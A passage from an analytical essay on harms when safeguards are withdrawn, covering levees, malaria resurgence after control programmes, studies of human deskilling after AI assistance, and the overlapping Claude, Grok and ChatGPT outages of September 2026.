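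As a result, up to 31 percent of homes and 22 percent of commercial buildings in the district face a higher long-term flood risk with the levees than without them. These buildings are mostly at the edge of the floodplain, where an ordinary flood would have been shallow or wouldn't have arrived at all. The comparison covers floods of every size and the years in which the levees hold, so the owners are worse off on balance. Their extra losses total $562,500 a year, only about 1 percent of the damage that the levees prevent. These losses come from the higher water and not from the levee effect, because the comparison uses the same buildings in both cases.

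Buildings that were built because of the levee would add to that excess. Pinter told UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* that a levee makes sense when it protects valuable, closely spaced buildings that already exist. Pinter's example of a mistake is Natomas, near Sacramento, where a levee went up around a largely undeveloped floodplain and developers then built billions of dollars' worth of property behind it.

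A breach isn't quite a withdrawal, since engineers usually repair the levee. Ouazad and Kahn simulate something closer, a levee system that wears out and that nobody replaces. In their model, residents gain at first but later, as the levees decay, end up worse off than if nobody had built them, though partly because housing has become more expensive and the city more spread out. People keep living behind the old levees for more than five decades.

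Ouazad and Kahn also question the idea that people move in only because they feel safe. They quote a 1977 argument by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Even if it would be best for nobody to build on a floodplain, a rational person may build there, knowing that the government will protect the houses once there are enough of them. In the simulations, a government that can't commit to letting levees wear out attracts three to four times as many people to the floodplain as one that can. A promise to keep a safeguard running can therefore increase people's losses if the promise fails.

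### Malaria after control programmes weaken

Malaria spreads when mosquitoes carry parasites from one person to another. A place's potential for transmission depends on its climate, its mosquitoes and how people live. Epidemiologists measure it with the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of new infections that one infection would cause if nobody were immune and nobody were fighting the disease. Spraying houses with insecticide reduces malaria but usually doesn't change this potential. When the spraying stops, malaria rises back towards the level that R₀ implies.

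*Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 208 reports and identified 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. It counted a resurgence only if malaria rose for more than a single year or season in a place where control efforts had earlier reduced it. The reports attributed 68 of the 75 at least partly to a weakened control programme, and only 24 to drugs or insecticides that no longer worked well.

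Lack of money was the most common reason for the weakening, accounting for somewhat more than half of the 68 cases (the paper's summary gives 39 and its main text 37). War or disaster disrupted 17 programmes, or 23 percent of all the resurgences (the text incorrectly gives 41 percent). Governments or donors deliberately stopped 17 programmes. These counts can overlap because one event could have several causes.

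The causes are less certain than the counts suggest. Only 45 of the 273 causal claims in the reports came with any in-depth analysis, though 27 of those 45 also concern weakened programmes. A review of resurgences also can't show how often malaria does not return after a programme weakens. Cohen and colleagues mention another study's list of 50 programmes that eliminated malaria, and only four of those appear among the resurgences they reviewed.

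Success often seems to have led to withdrawal. In Thailand, the share of blood tests that found malaria fell to 1.7 percent in 1969. Foreign aid for malaria control was phased out from 1970, and within six years the share had risen to 8 percent. Swaziland's programme shrank from 36 staff to seven after people there stopped thinking of malaria as a public health problem, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed. Cohen and colleagues call this an "out of sight, out of mind" paradox. Cost was another reason for withdrawal. In the highlands of western Kenya, the local government took over a spraying programme that cost as much as the district's entire health budget, and ended it.

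Whether malaria then exceeded the never-had level is a separate matter. These are some of the cases for which Cohen and colleagues report figures from before, during and after control:

| Place | Before control | Lowest level | After the programme weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 100 million cases a year (early 20th century) | About 100,000 (1965) | 6 million (1976) |
| Sri Lanka | 2.8 million cases (1946) | 17 (1963) | 538,000 (1969) |
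| Zanzibar | 76% of people infected (1957) | Below 5% (1967) | 54% on the main island (1973) |
| Garki, Nigeria | About 50% infected | Below 5% | About 50% |
| China | 6.8 million cases (1954) | 1.58 million (1959) | 10 million (1960) |

Sri Lanka's resurgence reached only about a fifth of the 1946 figure, though it was a catastrophic rise from the 17 cases of 1963. India's reached about 6 percent of the earlier level. In Garki, malaria returned to its level before control. China is the only place in the table where malaria exceeded that level, and natural disasters struck there in between, which might have increased malaria even in a country that had never tried to control it. The figures from before control are also only a rough guide to how much malaria there would have been without any control, because populations, farming and medicine changed in the meantime.

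So most of the famous resurgences look like the ordinary loss of a very large benefit. Cohen and colleagues define a resurgence as a return towards the baseline, and treat an overshoot caused by lost immunity as a separate, hypothetical possibility.

### Losing immunity

People who catch malaria repeatedly become immune gradually. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* (Greenwood, Zongo and colleagues, 2022) reports that they first gain protection against severe disease, then against milder illness, and finally some protection against infection itself. A child kept free of malaria by drugs doesn't build up this immunity. If the drugs stop at a fixed age and the mosquitoes are still there, the child faces malaria with less immunity than other children of the same age. The effect is similar to the decay of an existing protection, although here the immunity never developed.

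Trials of these drugs include a group that never had the drug, which the history of national programmes can't provide. Researchers give some children the drug and others a placebo, then stop and compare how often each group falls ill. In the year after one season of preventive treatment, treated children in Burkina Faso had 12 percent more malaria than the placebo group (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 20 percent). In a similar trial in Mali, the increase was 9 percent, and the interval just included zero. *Morbidity from Malaria in Children*, which reports the Burkina Faso trial, found no shift in the ages at which children fell ill.

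*The promise and potential challenges of intermittent preventive treatment for malaria* describes a trial in Tanzania that found a much bigger effect. Infants who took a preventive drug weekly during their first year had fewer bouts of malaria that year than the placebo group, but twice as many the year after. By age four, the treated children had suffered slightly more bouts of ordinary malaria in total than the untreated ones, but fewer severe bouts.

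These children were worse off at that point, and slightly worse off on balance for ordinary malaria. *Advances in population-based interventions to control falciparum malaria* therefore slightly overstates the case when it claims that the later harm has always been smaller than the benefit. But severe malaria is what kills children, so the drug may well have been worth taking. In the three trials of seasonal treatment that Greenwood and colleagues discuss, in Gambia, Burkina Faso and Mali, treatment prevented far more cases than it added afterwards.

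Some children in the Gambian trial received seasonal drugs for a single year and others for as many as five. After the drugs stopped, malaria rose most among children who had taken them from the age of three months to five years, so the rebound seems to have been larger after longer protection.

The speed of withdrawal probably matters too. Greenwood and colleagues expect the most trouble from measures that protect very well and then stop abruptly, as most preventive drugs do. Bed nets wear out slowly, so their owners may catch enough mild infections to build up some immunity. Researchers have found no increase in malaria deaths among older children after nets were introduced. In Tanzania, young children who always slept under a net were still more likely to be alive in early adulthood.

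Malaria could overshoot its original level if mosquito net distribution stopped suddenly. *Repeated mass distributions and continuous distribution of long-lasting insecticidal nets* simulates 32 years of net distribution followed by none. Malaria quickly rises above its original level, then slowly declines to it. Where people originally received about four infectious bites a year, the burden of illness and death temporarily reaches up to three times the original level. Where they received 64 or more, the overshoot is fairly small, perhaps because people bitten so often soon regain their immunity.

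This excess harm is not inevitable. Ugandan infants who took a preventive drug every four weeks had fewer bouts of malaria than those who took it every twelve weeks, both during treatment and in the year after both groups stopped. Better treatment can also limit the damage. In Bissau, the capital of Guinea-Bissau, the share of people carrying malaria fell from about 50 percent to 3 percent between 1995 and 2003. The resurgence that followed did not increase mortality, according to *Malaria Transmission in Bissau, Guinea-Bissau between 1995 and 2012* (Ursing, Rombo and colleagues, 2014).

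### When is a safeguard worth having if it may be withdrawn?

A simple model relates the size of the excess harm to the chance of withdrawal. I made up the model and its numbers for illustration, and they don't come from the studies above. Let B be the harm that a safeguard averts each year. Let q be the yearly rate of withdrawal, which stays the same however long the safeguard has been running. Let S be the excess harm that withdrawal causes, meaning all the harm above what it would have been had the safeguard never existed, added up until harm returns to that level.

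The safeguard then runs for 1/q years on average. Ignoring discounting, its expected benefit is B/q and the expected excess harm is S, so it is worth having if

q < B/S

With B = 10 and S = 100, the threshold is 0.1, or one withdrawal every ten years on average. The firm's monitor prevents 8 damaging actions a month and losing it causes 45 extra ones, so it's worth renting if its expected life is more than about five and a half months. Greater reliability always helps here, because it adds years of benefit without increasing the harm caused by withdrawal.

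But S may well depend on how long the safeguard has run. People build more houses behind a levee each year, and the children in Gambia who had the longest protection had the largest rebound. If the safeguard runs for T years and S = kT, each year adds k to the eventual excess. The expected excess harm is then k/q and the expected benefit is B/q, so the safeguard is worth having if and only if B exceeds k, however often such safeguards fail.

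Now suppose that the excess grows with the square of the running time, so S = sT². This could happen when two changes grow steadily and multiply each other, such as the number of houses behind a levee and the share of them that nobody has flood-proofed. With a constant rate of withdrawal, the average value of T² is 2/q², which makes the expected excess harm 2s/q². The safeguard is worth having only if B/q is greater than 2s/q², which means

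q > 2s/B

The inequality is now reversed, so the safeguard is worth having only if it fails often enough. The table compares a fixed excess with one that grows with the square of time, using B = 10 and s = 0.5.

| q | Average running time | Expected benefit | Net result if S = 100 | Expected excess if S = 0.5T² | Net result if S = 0.5T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 50 | −50 | 25 | +25 |
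| 0.1 | 10 years | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 200 | +100 | 400 | −200 |

A safeguard that lasts 20 years on average is the best of the three if the excess is fixed, but by far the worst if the excess grows with the square of time, because doubling the average running time then doubles the benefit and quadruples the excess. Much of that excess comes from unusually long runs. A safeguard that always lasted exactly 20 years would break even, with a benefit and an excess of 200 each. Random withdrawal doubles the expected excess, because a 40-year run brings twice the benefit of a 20-year run but four times the excess.

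### Why reliability might not backfire after all

This result depends on some strong assumptions, including that the safeguard is certain to be withdrawn eventually. In the model, a more reliable safeguard only postpones the loss, and the loss grows in the meantime. In reality, the need for the safeguard may end before it is withdrawn. For example, economic development can lower a region's potential for malaria until the region no longer needs spraying.

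Suppose the need ends at a yearly rate r, and withdrawing the safeguard afterwards does no harm. The expected benefit becomes B/(q + r), and the expected excess harm 2sq/(q + r)³. With r = 0.1, the safeguard with q = 0.05 now has an expected benefit of about 67 and an expected excess harm of about 15, so it's clearly worth having. As q approaches zero, so does the expected excess harm, because the safeguard almost always outlasts the need for it.

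Discounting future harm at a yearly rate r gives the same formulas. The 4 percent rate that Haer and colleagues use for dikes would make the safeguard with q = 0.05 worthwhile, with a benefit of about 111 and an excess of about 69.

The model also assumes that S can grow forever, but it usually can't. A firm that has dismissed all its reviewers has none left to dismiss, and a child's immunity can't fall below zero. If the excess stopped growing when it reached 100, the safeguard that lasts 20 years on average would bring a benefit of 200 against an excess of at most 100. Making the safeguard more reliable would help again once the other protections could weaken no further. Exposure could still keep S growing if people put more at stake every year.

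The model also assumes that nobody tries to restore or replace the safeguard, so the excess harm runs its full course. Malaria programmes have often acted to limit such harm. In Uganda, malaria surged after a spraying programme ended, and control recovered when spraying resumed. Madagascar had a similar experience with the insecticide DDT. If a quick response cut s from 0.5 to below 0.25, the 20-year safeguard would be worth having even if it were certain to be withdrawn eventually.

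The model's least realistic assumption may be that people learn nothing while the safeguard runs. In the model, frequent failure helps only because it keeps T small. Planned tests could also keep T small, without giving up the safeguard. If the firm switched off its monitor every five years under close supervision, found which other protections had lapsed and rebuilt them, the excess could not exceed 0.5 × 5², or 12.5, however long the monitor lasted.

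## How do people perform when an AI they have used is taken away?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the people who run automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator the rest, often the hardest part. The operator also has to take over when the machine fails, but gets little practice because the machine normally does the work. Bainbridge argued that someone who has only monitored a process for years may in effect be a beginner again. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on operator training.

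Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability through using an automated aid. People can also fail to gain an ability because the aid did the work while they were supposed to be learning. Either way, they may perform worse without the aid than if they had never had it. As in the malaria drug trials, researchers can test for this by giving AI to a random half of the participants, taking it away, and testing everybody without it.

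### Fractions and reading questions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied the loss of AI help in three experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, which took about 13 minutes, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and one group could ask a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Former AI users solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

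Liu and colleagues admit a problem with this result. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If the same share of the AI group had been removed, about 44 more AI users would have been excluded. If those 44 had solved none of the final problems, the remaining AI users would have averaged about 75 percent, matching the control group. That assumption is extreme, but the uneven exclusions make the first experiment weak evidence by itself.

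The second experiment, with 667 people, tested everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared and excluded people based only on that test, which removed about 12 percent of each group. The control group had a side panel of worked examples that disappeared when the chatbot did, so both groups lost a source of help. The gap was smaller than in the first experiment, with former AI users solving 71 percent of the final problems and the control group 77 percent. Former AI users skipped 10 percent of the problems and the control group 7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who had solved every problem in the first test, former AI users solved 78 percent of the final problems and the control group 85 percent.

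In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. AI users had the chatbot for the first five questions but not for the last three. On those last three, they solved 76 percent and skipped 8 percent, while the control group solved 89 percent and skipped 1 percent. Dropping the two weakest AI users, to make the groups equal in size, raised the AI users' solve rate only to 78 percent.

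In the two better-designed experiments, former AI users scored 6 and 13 percentage points below people who never had the AI. Some of this gap comes from lost effort rather than lost ability. Skipped problems counted as unsolved, and the additional skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so people who had just been getting answers on demand had little reason to start calculating. An employee who has to finish the job might try harder.

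### Learning something new with AI

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill that people pick up within the hour, unlike fractions, which most adults learned long ago. The 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked unaided for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which two of three randomly assigned groups could buy hints, and then unaided again. Each hint gave the correct position of one object and cost a fraction of a point. Participants earned money for their points.

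In the final phase, people who had asked for hints placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so the comparison is not randomised. Of the 75 who never asked, 33 had hints available but didn't use them, and they may already have been better at puzzles.

The randomised comparison gives weaker evidence. Between the first and last phases, people with no AI improved by 1.95 objects per minute and people offered cheap hints improved by 1.32, a difference that only just passes a lenient statistical test. All three groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who had been offered cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people with no AI.

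The AI could have done harm in this experiment even if nobody lost a skill. All the groups improved, and only a comparison with the control group shows that the hint users might have improved more without the hints.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger effect among 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged about 50 percent and the control group about 65 percent. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports 67 percent for the control group, but the paper's gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is about 15 percentage points. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes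 writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the control group had made more errors and had to fix them. The software firm's reviewers would need this skill after losing their monitor. Gan and Gan asked how a firm can know that its experienced staff can still spot errors. Shen and Tamkin's result raises the same doubt about newer staff, who may never have learned how.

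It has become hard to keep a control group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. For the main study, they checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked participants not to use other tools, so some may have cheated, which could have widened or narrowed the gap.

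### Two studies that found no loss

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business. They had to work out the cause from a short report and propose a solution, and a random half had an AI assistant. Better answers could earn them up to about $18. The AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and 0.83 among more educated ones. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread of scores.)

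The AI users then lost access to the assistant, and everyone explained the cause of the problem again and answered two multiple-choice questions. Former AI users did no worse than the control group. Those with less education scored 0.171 standard deviations higher, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The gain for more educated participants was 0.071 standard deviations and could be due to chance.

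The follow-up questions concerned the same business, so anyone who had read a correct diagnosis from the AI could repeat it a few minutes later. Former AI users did better on the question about the cause but not on the multiple-choice questions. Cruces and colleagues avoid describing the improvement as learning. They also suspect that 13 percent of the control group secretly used AI, which would make the measured difference between the groups too small.

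The result still matters for real withdrawals. An employee whose AI goes offline halfway through a project keeps whatever the AI has already found. They may well finish that project better than someone who never had the AI, but they would have trouble with the next one.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, tested people on new problems. In their main comparison, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with help from a chat assistant that had access to the best move, then played two different endings alone. Another 100 people, recruited through the same channels, played all three endings without AI. Othello players try to fill a board of 64 squares with discs of their own colour. In the first game, players with the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 discs, against 21.5 for those without it. In the two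 later games, which everyone played alone, the former AI users averaged 0.25 more discs than the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more.

This is a fairly precise finding of no difference, since a loss of more than about 0.6 discs, a tenth of what the assistant had added, looks unlikely. But the former AI users had missed only one game's worth of unaided practice. Li and colleagues also required them to send the assistant at least five messages and admitted only people who could write a decent prompt, so these players probably used the AI more thoughtfully than most.

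### The colonoscopy dispute

All of these participants used AI for less than an hour, mostly on tasks that had no consequences for them. The best-known evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

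*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

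Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while the doctors got used to the system. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

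Detection of more serious growths did not fall. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. These counts are too small to rule out a change, but the study found no direct evidence that doctors missed the most dangerous growths.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so detection might have changed for reasons unrelated to the AI. Patients seen after the AI was introduced were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without AI. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of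 the searching. If they hurried more that winter, detection would have fallen regardless of the AI.

Other doctors accepted the fall but disagreed about what it meant. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe it as skill reallocation. If the AI reliably spots growths, a doctor may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This account is reasonable while the doctor still has the AI, but without it the doctor has to spot the growths unaided.

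In a letter published alongside, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees. They cite a study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had an AI, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. Trainees who start that way might never learn to search the screen themselves. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating and say that proper trials must determine whether the effect is real.

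A longer study from Japan suggests the opposite. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some done with AI and some without. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in their examinations without AI, and those with low rates showed no significant change. This study has no group of doctors who never used AI either, so it can't rule out that they would have improved faster without AI. But its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that regular use quickly ruins a good doctor's detection skills.

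*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, agrees that deskilling may be less of a problem there, but points out that doctors without the AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the AI draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, switching it off might help some patients, and the adenoma detection rate would be a poor measure of the effect on patients.

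*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) is a selective review based on searches in July and August 2026. The only direct evidence it found on doctors' unaided skill after AI use was the Polish study, which it classes as an early signal. That seems about right, although the review doesn't discuss the Japanese study.

Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the AI failed without being switched off. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The readers had no warning when the AI missed a cancer. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

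If the Polish result is real and permanent withdrawal would have the same effect, whether AI left patients better off on balance depends partly on how long doctors take to recover, which nobody has measured. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised detection by 8 percentage points, from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. If a centre used AI for every examination for a year and then lost it, cancelling out that gain would take 16 months of detection 6 points below the level it would have had without ever using AI (8 × 12 ÷ 6 = 16). Budzyń and colleagues point out that the 8 points may be too high, because trials compare AI with the unaided work of doctors who may have got worse through using it.

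### Four days without a language model

In Oh, Lee and colleagues' *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea stopped using them for four working days. Six were students, and the others included a software developer, a DJ and an English teacher. Participants wrote at least five diary entries a day, whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot, and then had interviews lasting about an hour.

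They all found going without the chatbot uncomfortable, and the developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". They misjudged how long tasks would take, and some put work off or accepted a lower standard, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English. Several disliked asking colleagues for help because they feared being a burden, but some who did ask got better help than the chatbot had given them. Some also understood their work better and felt more strongly that it was their own.

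A study like this can reveal responses that nobody had thought to measure. Liu and colleagues could count skipped fraction problems, but their experiments couldn't have shown that people postpone work, lower their standards or avoid asking a colleague. The diaries also suggest why people respond this way. Interviews with ten people can't establish how common these responses are, though, especially since Oh and colleagues chose participants for their dependence on chatbots. Nobody scored the participants' work or compared it with the work of people who had never used AI. Participants who say AI has damaged their skills may be right, but they are guessing how skilled they would be if they had never used it.

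The study's short, fixed period probably made doing without the chatbot look easier than it would be in a real withdrawal. One participant said afterwards that she could now start on the things she had been putting off, which wouldn't be possible if the chatbot were gone for good. Another said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. An outage or a national ban would also affect the people with the most to lose, who could choose not to join the study.

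### Who fell below the never-had level?

The table sorts the results by the comparison each study makes.

| Task | Use of AI before the test | Compared with | Unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (second experiment) | Under 15 minutes | People without AI | Below: 71% solved, against 77% |
| Reading questions | Under 13 minutes | People without AI | Below: 76% solved, against 89% |
| New programming library | Up to 35 minutes | People without AI | Below: about 50% on a quiz, against 65% |
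| Logic puzzles | 20 minutes | People without AI | Equally accurate, but slower after cheap hints |
| Othello | One endgame | People without AI | No reliable difference |
| Business case | About 10 minutes | People without AI | No worse, and slightly better among the less educated |
| Colonoscopy, Poland | About three months | The same doctors earlier | Below their earlier level; never-had level unknown |
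| Colonoscopy, Japan | Up to three years | The same doctors earlier | At or above their earlier level; never-had level unknown |
| Various jobs and studies, South Korea | Already a habit | Nobody | Not measured |

People can therefore do worse after using AI than if they had never had it. The best evidence is Liu and colleagues' second experiment, which is the largest and deals with the obvious objections. Shen and Tamkin's experiment also supports this conclusion. But the effect doesn't appear every time, and the gap of 6 points is modest. The two studies with the longest use can't test this, because neither has a group that never used AI.

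### What might reconcile the results

How people used the AI may be part of the explanation. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and found that those who let the AI write or debug the code averaged below 40 percent on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain things averaged 65 percent or more, although some of these groups had only two or three people.

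The studies that found no loss overall show a similar pattern. Othello players who explained their thinking in at least 40 percent of their messages later beat the group without AI by about 1.8 discs. In Argentina, people who got a lot of help did much better on the follow-up if they had also spent a long time on the task. After accounting for initial ability and time spent working on each puzzle alone, Wu and colleagues found that the number of hints people asked for didn't predict how much they learned.

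Participants in all these studies chose how to use the AI, so the pattern might reflect the kind of person who asks for explanations. Liu and colleagues' data give good reason to suspect this. The 37 people who had the chatbot but reported not using it solved 89 percent of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group. The chatbot can't have taught them fractions if they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more determined than average. People who asked only for answers may have been less determined from the start, even though all the groups had scored about the same on the first test.

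One trial varied the AI itself. According to Liu and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave school students help from GPT-4 with maths practice, and the students later did worse without it. A version that acted more like a tutor reduced the harm, which suggests that the type of help matters, not just the type of person.

The tests also required different skills. People who have to recall a solution benefit from having seen a good one, as in Argentina. Solving a new problem takes practice, and AI users may have had less of it. The amount of missed practice matters too. One game of Othello doesn't teach much, so the players who had help missed little, whereas people who solved logic puzzles alone nearly doubled their speed during the experiment.

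How well people perform with an AI is a poor guide to how well they perform without it. The Othello players who most often asked for the best move did better than others while they had the assistant and worse afterwards. Wu and colleagues used people's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the last, and overestimated those who had used hints. The Othello players who had used AI also seem to have overestimated themselves, since they rated their success in the unaided games higher than the comparison group rated theirs but played no better. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were more realistic, and those with AI reported learning less. A firm that judged its staff by their work with AI could easily choose the wrong people to take over when the AI fails.

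### Why minutes say little about years

Ten minutes of chatbot help can't erase something a person learned at school. If every 15-minute session lowered scores by another 6 percentage points, Liu and colleagues' participants would be unable to solve any fraction problems after about three hours, which wouldn't happen. The experiment must have measured something else, such as a drop in motivation or a missed chance to warm up, and either could wear off by the next day. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and say they don't know how long the effect lasts.

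Years of reliance could have different effects. Skills fade when people don't use them, which hardly matters over ten minutes but might over ten years. The effect of habit could also grow, as Liu and colleagues suggest, because each quick answer makes unaided work feel slower and the next request more tempting. But over the years people may also learn when to ask for an answer and when to work something out, and many will keep using the underlying skill in other parts of their job.

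The harm also depends on how quickly people recover, but none of these studies tracked people as they relearned a skill. A trial could assign some teams to use AI for several years and others to work without it, then test everyone without AI over the following months. Few employers would agree to keep teams off AI for that long, and the tests would also give staff practice, which is a possible remedy for lost skills.

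An organisation can lose an ability even if none of its employees forgets anything. Bainbridge noticed in 1983 that automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have this experience. The Polish doctors had practised for at least eight years before the study and presumably learned to find adenomas without AI. A hospital that has used AI for 20 years will employ many doctors who trained with it from the beginning, and no study of today's experts can show how well those doctors would search for adenomas without it.

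## What have outages, bans and discontinued AI services done?

Researchers in a laboratory can choose who loses an AI and when, but outages and bans take one away from millions of people in the middle of their work, so economists have to find a comparison group afterwards. That group is nearly always people who still have the AI, or the same people a few days earlier, so the comparison shows only what users lost.

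### The outages of 3 September 2026

Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, three of the most widely used AI services, failed within 80 minutes of each other on the morning of 3 September 2026. The times below are in New York time and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap*.

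| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:23 | 12:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 9:30 | About 13:00 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 10:43 | 12:55, after a first fix at 11:17 | A routing error |

All three services had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, from 10:43 to 11:17. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down together.

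None of the services failed completely for everybody. Claude's errors affected its most powerful models, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). The less powerful Claude Sonnet kept working, and many conversations already under way survived, according to *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog that collects criticisms of AI. Most Claude models had recovered by 11:49, Schoon reported at the time in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (2026).

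Google's Gemini may have been the fourth service to fail. Users complained about it between about 10:45 and 11:15, but Google recorded no incident. The complaints coincided almost exactly with the worst of ChatGPT's problems. People leaving ChatGPT may have overloaded Gemini, or something that both services used may have failed.

### Coincidence, shared equipment or displaced users?

The evidence for a shared cause is strongest for Claude and Grok. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that the deal covers all the capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing giving the price as $1.25 billion a month. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them. If Anthropic was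 one of them, that would also explain why some Claude models failed while others kept running, since they may run on different machines. Neither company has confirmed the connection.

A Memphis failure wouldn't directly explain ChatGPT's trouble, which began more than an hour later and which OpenAI blamed on a routing error. Some users suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, and a surge of traffic can expose a routing fault, but OpenAI has not linked the error to extra users. Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare, whose networks carry much of the internet's traffic, showed no major failure that morning.

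Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own figures for 90 days, about 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude. Suppose ChatGPT had four two-hour outages and Claude had six, all at random times during working hours. Outages of the two services would then overlap by coincidence about once every 16 months. If Grok failed as often as ChatGPT, outages of all three would overlap only about once every 57 years.

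So three unrelated failures look unlikely. One failure that hit both Claude and Grok, plus an unrelated error at OpenAI, would need only one coincidence, which should happen every year or two. This calculation is rough, and it underestimates how often companies that update their systems at similar times of day fail together. But it makes this explanation more plausible than no connection at all, or a single cause for all three failures, which nobody has found.

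Whether or not the failures that morning shared a cause, they had the effect of a correlated failure on any firm that used one service as a backup for the other. If the software firm had run its monitor on Claude Opus with ChatGPT as the backup, it could have lost both. Claude Sonnet would have been the better backup, although it comes from the same company as Opus. On another day, a fault in Anthropic's login system might take out every Claude model and leave ChatGPT running, so a firm can't choose a good backup just by picking a different company. It has to find out which computers, networks and logins each service needs, and customers often can't.

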